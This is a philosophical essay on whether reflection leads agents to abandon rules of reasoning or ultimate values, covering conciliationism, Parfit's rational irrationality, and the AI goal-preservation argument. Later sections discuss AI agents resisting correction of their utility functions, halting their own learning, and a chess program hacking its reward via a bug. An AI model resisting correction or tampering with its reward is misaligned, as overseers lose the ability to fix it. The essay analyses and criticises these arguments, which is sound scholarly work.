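People often give up particular rules of reasoning, commonly on other people's advice. A manager who trusts her impressions of job applicants may stop when a colleague shows her how her last twenty choices turned out. Evidence changed her mind, so she has not rejected rationality itself. Reflection is very likely to lead people to reject particular rules in this way, and doing so is part of a good education.

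The rule of listening to others is harder to apply when people disagree about the rule itself. On the conciliatory view, if someone as well informed and capable as you disagrees with you, you should move towards their opinion. Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, imagines that Connie is 99 per cent confident of this view when she meets Steadman, who is just as capable and just as sure that people may stand firm. By her own view, her confidence should fall to about 50 per cent. But then she thinks there is an even chance that Steadman's view is right, in which case she should have stayed at 99. If she averages the two recommendations, she rises to about 75. At 75 she has more reason to conciliate again, and the average falls to about 62.

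Matt Weiner showed that this process can settle down. If Connie was certain at the start, her final confidence $c$ has to satisfy

$$c = 0.5\,c + 1\,(1-c)$$

which gives $c = 2/3$. Christensen finds even this stable answer odd, because the more likely she thinks the conciliatory view is, the more it lowers her confidence in it.

Elga (2007), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, argues that the conciliatory view gives incoherent advice. In an example that Christensen quotes, a person following method M should adopt a certain belief on seeing lightning and then a rainbow. Under M, the person should also switch to method N on seeing the lightning, and under N they should adopt an incompatible belief when the rainbow appears. Nobody can follow all of M's advice. The conciliatory view has the same defect, because it includes advice on how to respond to every disagreement and also advice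 to stop relying on the view when enough good philosophers reject it.

Elga's solution is to be conciliatory about almost everything except how to respond to disagreement, where people should stay certain of their rule. Elga defends this exemption against the charge of special pleading by arguing that every fundamental rule needs one to be consistent. Elga (2010) imagines a reader complaining that a magazine with strict standards for toasters and cars has ranked itself first among consumer magazines for twenty-eight years. If the magazine ranked a rival first, however, it would be advising readers not to rely on its own rankings.

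Christensen doubts that anyone could rationally stay certain in this way. A person who accepts Elga's solution has reached it by the same fallible reasoning she uses on every other philosophical question. She would have to believe that she is unusually reliable on this one topic, or that she got lucky where better philosophers did not. Christensen also thinks Elga's argument proves too much, because it would equally refute the advice to become less confident in an opinion formed in ten minutes when many cleverer people have thought about it for much longer and all reject it.

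The argument also assumes that doubts about a rule should weaken its influence on one's other beliefs. Connie could lose confidence in conciliation and go on conciliating without breaking the rule, but she would be guiding her beliefs by a rule she seriously doubts. Christensen doesn't recommend this, because the appeal of the conciliatory view itself comes from the idea that people who suspect their own reasoning should adjust their beliefs. Dixon, in *No Hope for Conciliationism*, thinks the difficulty is permanent and that philosophers should abandon the view.

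Exempting a rule from itself makes it consistent but not credible. A sect could let its members doubt everything except its rule for handling doubt, and that rule would also be consistent. If Connie does give up conciliation, taking reasons seriously will have led her to reject something she thought was central to being reasonable.

### Becoming irrational on purpose

People can also decide that they would be better off if they were less rational. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) returns to a case that Parfit had based on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to kill the man's children one by one until he does. If the man obeys, the robber may still kill the whole family so that nobody can identify him. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane. Threats no longer affect him, so the robber's best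 choice is to leave.

Parfit thought it was rational for the man to take the drug but irrational to do what he does under its influence, such as burning his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. David Gauthier disagreed, arguing that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it, and that the crazy behaviour is useful because it convinces the robber. Parfit then changed the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. Burning the manuscripts now achieves nothing, and it is hard to believe that it is still rational.

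Another of Parfit's examples shows why such irrationality should be temporary. A man on a desert island makes himself ignore all threats so that his companion, who has a bomb, cannot enslave him. The companion then threatens to blow them both up unless the man hands over a coconut. A rescue party has just landed, so the man will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. But if his disposition to ignore threats is too strong, he will refuse and die.

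Few people will be in the position of the robber's victim, which requires an emergency, a suitable drug and an opponent who can see its effects, but milder cases are common. A patient may avoid learning her chances of survival because she copes better without knowing them, and a swimmer may talk herself into believing that she is bound to win. Reflection can quite easily lead people to make such choices, but they still use their judgement to decide when to suspend it.

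The benefits of irrationality would not show that rationality is a mistake, either. Gauthier argued that, under the usual self-interested theory of rationality, people should believe his theory instead because they would be better off, and he took this to support his theory. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection. If the usual theory is true, Gauthier's is false, because the two are incompatible. If the usual theory is false, its recommendations about what to believe don't matter. Similarly, the swimmer's practical reason to believe she will win is no evidence that she will. But when one of Lewis's methods recommends a rival, it does so because the rival seems more accurate, which is a reason to stop trusting the original method.

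### Giving up reasons altogether

A more thorough rejection would be to stop responding to reasons of any kind. Suppose a woman decides that reasoning is only a set of habits people copy from one another, and that no argument deserves her trust. She reached this conclusion by argument, but that needn't make her position absurd. Ancient sceptics compared their arguments to a purgative, which leaves the body along with everything it flushes out. If she trusts reasoning and uses it to conclude that she shouldn't, then by its own standard she should stop.

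But her conclusion gives her no more reason to stop reasoning than to carry on, and she will presumably still look both ways before she crosses the road. Reflection therefore seems very unlikely to end with her giving up reasoning. People do lose the ability to respond to reasons, but usually through dementia, injury or terror, regardless of what they had concluded about rationality.

Reflection is much more likely to lead someone to care less about being rational. In *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, Elijah Millgram recalls Nietzsche's idea that a person thoroughly trained in intellectual honesty ends up questioning its value. Millgram thinks Nietzsche exaggerated, but that this happens more than occasionally. A scholar who had always wanted the truth, whatever the consequences, might come to think that some truths are not worth the misery they cause. If she no longer wants them for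 their own sake, she has lost an ultimate value. But she lost it by weighing truth against misery, so she is still responding to reasons.

### Whether ultimate values are as stable

The capacity to respond to reasons is hard to reject by reflection because people use it whenever they reflect. Reflection depends on few ultimate values in this way. A monk can question his vocation by thinking about his friendships, or about what he has seen in the monastery, without relying on that vocation. He will probably go on reasoning, but this is no evidence that he will remain a monk. The defender of the reward-signal model gave a general reason for this, calling rationality and values "pretty orthogonal". If people can pursue almost any values rationally, we can infer very little about which values they will keep from the fact that they stay rational.

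Nozick and Stanovich think that rationality also demands rational integration, which John the smoker lacked as long as he wished he did not want to smoke. If John is firmly committed to rationality, his conflicting desires are less secure, because he is less willing to leave the conflict alone. But he could still resolve the conflict by becoming content to smoke. A miser who is glad to be a miser, and wants nothing that his hoarding prevents, has no conflict to resolve.

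The defender is therefore right that very different values are compatible with rationality, even if Nozick is right that some combinations of values are not. People also cannot choose between the compatible values by judging each by its own standard. The miser ranks lives by wealth and the monk by devotion, so each will rank his own way of life above the other's.

Holding some values makes them harder to achieve. A man who wants only his own happiness may learn from Mill's paradox that he would be happier if he cared about other things for their own sake. This gives him a practical reason to change, as the robber's victim had a reason to take the drug. It does not show that happiness was the wrong thing to want, so his case differs from Lewis's case of a method that recommends a more accurate rival. If he comes to love his garden and his neighbours, good reasoning will have helped to change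 his ultimate values without finding any mistake in the old ones.

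## Whether a rational agent would keep its ultimate values

The man who learned to love his garden and his neighbours in order to be happier used a value he already had to decide whether to acquire new ones. Several writers on artificial intelligence argue that an agent that decides in this way will usually refuse to change. Eliezer Yudkowsky's example is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it, because he does not want anyone to die and can foresee what he would do after taking it. The general argument has two premises:

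1. An agent chooses between options by the ultimate values it has when it chooses.
2. If it changes those values, its later self will usually do less to serve them.
3. So it will usually choose to keep them.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008), which argues that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions, the rules by which they score outcomes. In the transcript of his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against everything it had wanted. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the tendency to prevent such changes goal-content integrity. He restricts it to final goals because an intelligent agent constantly changes its subgoals as it learns.

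If the argument applies to people, a rational person would avoid any book, friend or journey that seemed likely to change her ultimate values.

### Scoring the same change twice

Suppose Ines gives her spare money to a children's hospital, and someone offers her a drug that would make her care only about wine.

| Over the next ten years | Ines refuses the drug | Ines takes the drug |
|---|---|---|
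| Children her money treats | 100 | 5 |
| Fine bottles she drinks | 2 | 80 |

Ines's present values give one point for each child and none for wine, so refusing the drug scores 100 and taking it scores 5. The values she would have afterwards give one point for each bottle and none for children, so refusing scores 2 and taking it scores 80. She has to decide before she takes the drug, so by the first premise she refuses. But if somebody slips the drug into her coffee, she will later have just as good a reason to refuse the antidote.

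The argument therefore doesn't justify the values an agent keeps. Gandhi's refusal seems wise because we share his horror of killing, but a murderer could use the same argument to refuse a pill that would make him gentle.

### Judging the future by present or future values

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into mathematics and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In their example, a program gets a reward for winning at chess and discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function. It could install one that returns 1, the highest possible score, whatever happens. Suppose that it now wins 60 per cent of its games, and that it would win only 10 per cent after the change, because it would no longer matter to the program which moves it made. The three agents score the two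 options differently:

| Agent | How it scores the future | Keep | Change | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 0.6 | 1 | Change |
| Ignorant | By its present function, assuming it will go on playing as it does now | 0.6 | 0.6 | Either |
| Realistic | By its present function, predicting how it will really play | 0.6 | 0.1 | Keep |

Everitt and colleagues prove that nothing can score higher for the hedonistic agent than installing the function that always returns 1. If rewards count for less the later they come, by a factor of $\gamma$ at each step, this gives the agent a total of

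$$1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

which is the most that any agent in the model can get. The ignorant agent might damage itself by accident, since it does not take into account how a change would affect its later choices. The realistic agent may still alter itself, for example to run faster, but they prove that it will go on acting as well, by its original utility function, as it would have without the alteration. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each alteration would do.

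A realistic agent is defined as one that judges the future by its present values, so the theorem does not show that reason requires anyone to do this. Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that such an agent does well by its original utility function. Pettigrew thinks people should give some weight to the values of their later selves, so he rejects the first premise but can still accept the theorem. Giving later values all the weight is dangerous, however, as the hedonistic agent shows. A person who did so would take any drug that made her delighted with whatever happened, even if it left her lying in a ditch.

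Judging only by present values has drawbacks too. If designers gave a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it would resist their attempts to correct the function. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned, the agent would want to modify itself to stop learning. A student who reasoned this way would leave university as soon as she noticed that her courses were changing her values.

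### Changes that nobody chooses

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that an agent can abandon a goal without failing at means-end rationality. The agent hasn't abandoned the goal while it still has it, and once it does, rationality no longer requires it to take the means to that goal.

This does not seem to work for Gandhi. He is still a pacifist when he decides whether to take the pill, so he has to judge by pacifist values, which refusing would serve better.

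The timing argument is more convincing when no act brings about the change. On Williams's account of deliberation, a man can lose his desire for fame by imagining an ordinary week of being famous. He never compares keeping the desire with losing it and chooses the option that is worse by his own standards. Many changes that come from reflection are like this, so the first premise, which is about choices, doesn't apply to them. It applies only to the earlier decision to reflect, and the man would have had this reason not to reflect only if he had foreseen that he would lose the desire.

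A comment in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* adds that someone who believes an act is wrong may have a reason not to become a person who will do it. The general argument cannot rely on such beliefs, since it is supposed to hold for any goal. This may explain why the Gandhi example makes the argument look stronger than it is. Few people would expect him to refuse a pill that only made him prefer coffee to tea.

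### Whether present values would suffer

The tea and coffee example also raises a doubt about the second premise. A woman who loves opera for its own sake wants to hear it as long as she loves it, but she may not want to hear it at seventy if it bores her by then. If she stops loving it, none of her earlier desires is frustrated. Ines, by contrast, wants children to get treatment whether or not she will still care about them. Bostrom relies on values like hers, since he argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals in the future if it still has them then.

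The second premise also becomes less plausible when an agent has several ultimate values. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), which examines arguments that advanced AI systems would resist being switched off, points out that something can serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. The same is true of keeping a value. Suppose a barrister values success, her marriage and her health, each for its own sake. If she keeps her ambition, she can expect them to score 9, 3 and 2, a total of 14. If her ambition faded, she could expect 4, 7 and 7, a total of 18. So she has reason to let it fade, even though she gives success the same weight as each of the other two.

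*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom also needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, which is far from obvious for some values. A man who values loyalty may think it requires him to stand by his friends today, not to maximise the number of loyal acts in his lifetime. It is then unclear whether a change that made him less loyal in ten years would go against his present value.

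Other people sometimes reward an agent for changing its ultimate values. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) suggests that a very poor system might accept payment for altering its goals to promote a marketer's products. In Bostrom's example, an agent whose goals are visible to possible partners may get better deals by adopting a final goal of honouring its commitments.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. A more powerful machine orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If it refuses, the other machine will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, the other machine will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips. The first machine gives up its goal because doing so will result in more paperclips.

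Even Gandhi might take a pill on such terms. The LessWrong user erratio imagines a pill that would make murder seem acceptable to Gandhi but leave his other values alone, and asks whether Gandhi should take it if he were the only person who could stop a catastrophe by killing someone. In *The tale of Gandhi and the devil*, a story on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gandhi weighs a fortune for good causes against losing 20 per cent of his goodness. He reasons that he is near the end of his life and that the loss would not make him actively evil.

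He should also consider that the devil may come back with a second offer. A slightly worse Gandhi would judge that offer, and he might accept less in return. After ten bargains, each taking away a fifth of his remaining goodness, he would have about 11 per cent of it left. The original Gandhi might have refused all ten if the devil had offered them together.

In all these cases the agent's old values recommend the change, so they are exceptions to the conclusion and not to the first premise.

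### Agents that are unsure what they value

Ines knew exactly how to score her options, but few people do. Häggström thinks people lack clear insight into their final goals, if they have any, so they try one aim after another until something suits them. He regards this as confusion, not a sign of greater intelligence. But his example of a person as single-minded as a machine is a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose, which gives little reason to think that clarity of purpose is wise.

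Omohundro argues that agents will come under pressure to make their preferences consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep travelling in circles, and others could make money from her. Bostrom replies that people who don't expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit them lose little by being somewhat incoherent. He also notes that people may change some of their final goals to reduce inconsistencies. If Omohundro is right about the pressure, an agent may have to revise its values before it has a consistent set to protect. Ruth's two equilibria show that it can do this in more than one way.

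An agent can also have definite values and be uncertain what they are. In that case the first premise can favour reflection. Suppose Tomas is about to leave his savings either to a music school or to an animal sanctuary. He thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that music is what he cares about most, and a 40 per cent chance that it is animals. Giving to the cause he cares about most is worth 10 to him, and giving to the other is worth 2. If he decides now, he should choose the music school, with an expected value of

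$$0.6\times 10+0.4\times 2=6.8$$

Suppose a month of reflection would cost him 1 in time and worry. If it was certain to reveal what he cares about most, he could expect $10-1=9$, so he should reflect. If it gave the right answer only 80 per cent of the time, he could expect

$$0.8\times 10+0.2\times 2-1=7.4$$

which is still better than deciding now. But if it was right only 60 per cent of the time, the reflection would be worth nothing to him and he would have wasted the month.

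Bostrom notes that in standard models, information never has negative value, setting aside what it takes to get it. These models assume, among other things, that the agent doesn't care about knowledge or ignorance for its own sake. Tomas's calculation also assumes that his month of thinking reveals a preference he already has. If it instead turned him from a music lover into an animal lover, he would gladly give his money to the sanctuary, but by his current values the gift would be worth only 2. Either way, he might feel that he had discovered his true priorities. So the calculation gives him a reason to reflect only if he trusts reflection to reveal his values more often than it replaces them.

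### Agents that could choose their own goals

In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig objects that the goal-preservation argument rests on questionable assumptions about what goals are. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can operate without human guidance, but philosophers use the word for an agent that chooses its own goals. Totschnig argues that a machine with general intelligence could be autonomous in the philosophers' sense, because it might modify its final goal as it came to understand the world better.

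Something like this can happen to people. The believer whose ultimate desire was to obey God may lose her faith. She no longer thinks there is anyone to obey, so she has no reason to think that giving up the desire would make it less likely to be fulfilled. The second premise then gives her no reason to keep it. Bostrom mentions that an agent may restate its goal when its picture of what exists changes, but her old desire does not determine how she should restate it. She could choose to follow her conscience, keep up her community's traditions or seek whatever she had admired in God.

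Häggström replies to arguments of this kind more generally. He says an agent needs a standard for comparing goals before it can decide whether caring about ecosystems would be better than caring about paperclips. As long as its only goal is to make paperclips, its only standard is the number of paperclips. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a highly intelligent machine couldn't rise above this. Häggström answered that the final goal of a machine that did so would always have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not simply to make paperclips.

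The point about standards is persuasive for a machine with a single goal, because it has no other value by which to judge that goal. People have many values and can use some to question others, much as the sailors in Neurath's image stand on some planks of their ship while replacing others. A monk, for example, can use his love of his friends to question his vocation.

Häggström's answer to Lindenfors proves less, because it is another use of the redescription objection and no observation could count against it. It also describes people poorly. The monk may want to worship God for its own sake and still be willing to stop if he came to think worship was a mistake. That willingness concerns how he holds the desire. It does not make worship a means to something worthier, so the desire is still basic by Hubin's definition.

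Häggström allows that there may be objective moral facts that could lead a machine to change its goal. Bostrom avoids the issue by defining intelligence as skill in prediction, planning and finding means. By that definition, Parfit's Tuesday man can be extremely intelligent even if his preferences are irrational. The goal-preservation argument is thus about agents that are good at getting what they want. If Parfit is right that rationality also requires responding to what is worth wanting, a fully rational agent with bad values might give them up, even if its later self would serve them poorly.

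### The Russian nobleman

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman, a socialist, who intends to give the land he will inherit to the peasants. To bind his later self, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise not to consent, even if he later asks her to, and tells her to regard him as dead if he ever loses his ideals.

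Suppose he does ask her in middle age. Ordinarily, someone who receives a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit suggests the wife may feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that the middle-aged man cannot release her from it.

The nobleman behaves as the goal-preservation argument predicts. The peasants will still need land after he has lost his ideals, so by the standards of those ideals, what happens then will still matter. He also has a particular reason to distrust his later self, because he expects comfort and habit to change him, and neither has any bearing on who should own the land.

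But the promise also binds his wife if he changes his mind for better reasons. He might learn that peasants on a neighbouring estate had been given small plots and lost them to moneylenders within a year. His own ideals would then favour a different plan. He could have allowed for this by asking her to refuse if he cited comfort or expense, but to listen if he gave a reason his younger self would have accepted.

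It is harder to know what he should have told her about changes in the ideals themselves. At forty-five he might say that he hadn't understood at twenty-five what it is to have children, and that he now cares more about their future than about equality. The young man lacks that experience, but the older one has a great deal to gain from his new opinion. Carlsmith's problem about rival idealised selves arises here too, since each could claim to see more clearly than the other.

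Another heir might be proud of his rank and afraid that age will make him sentimental. He signs a document that forbids him ever to give land to the peasants, and makes his wife promise to hold him to it. He has protected his present values as carefully as the socialist did, but if he later came to pity the peasants, most of us would hope she broke her promise. If the socialist is right to bind himself and this man is not, it must be because the peasants have a good claim to the land, not because the values each man protects are his earlier ones.
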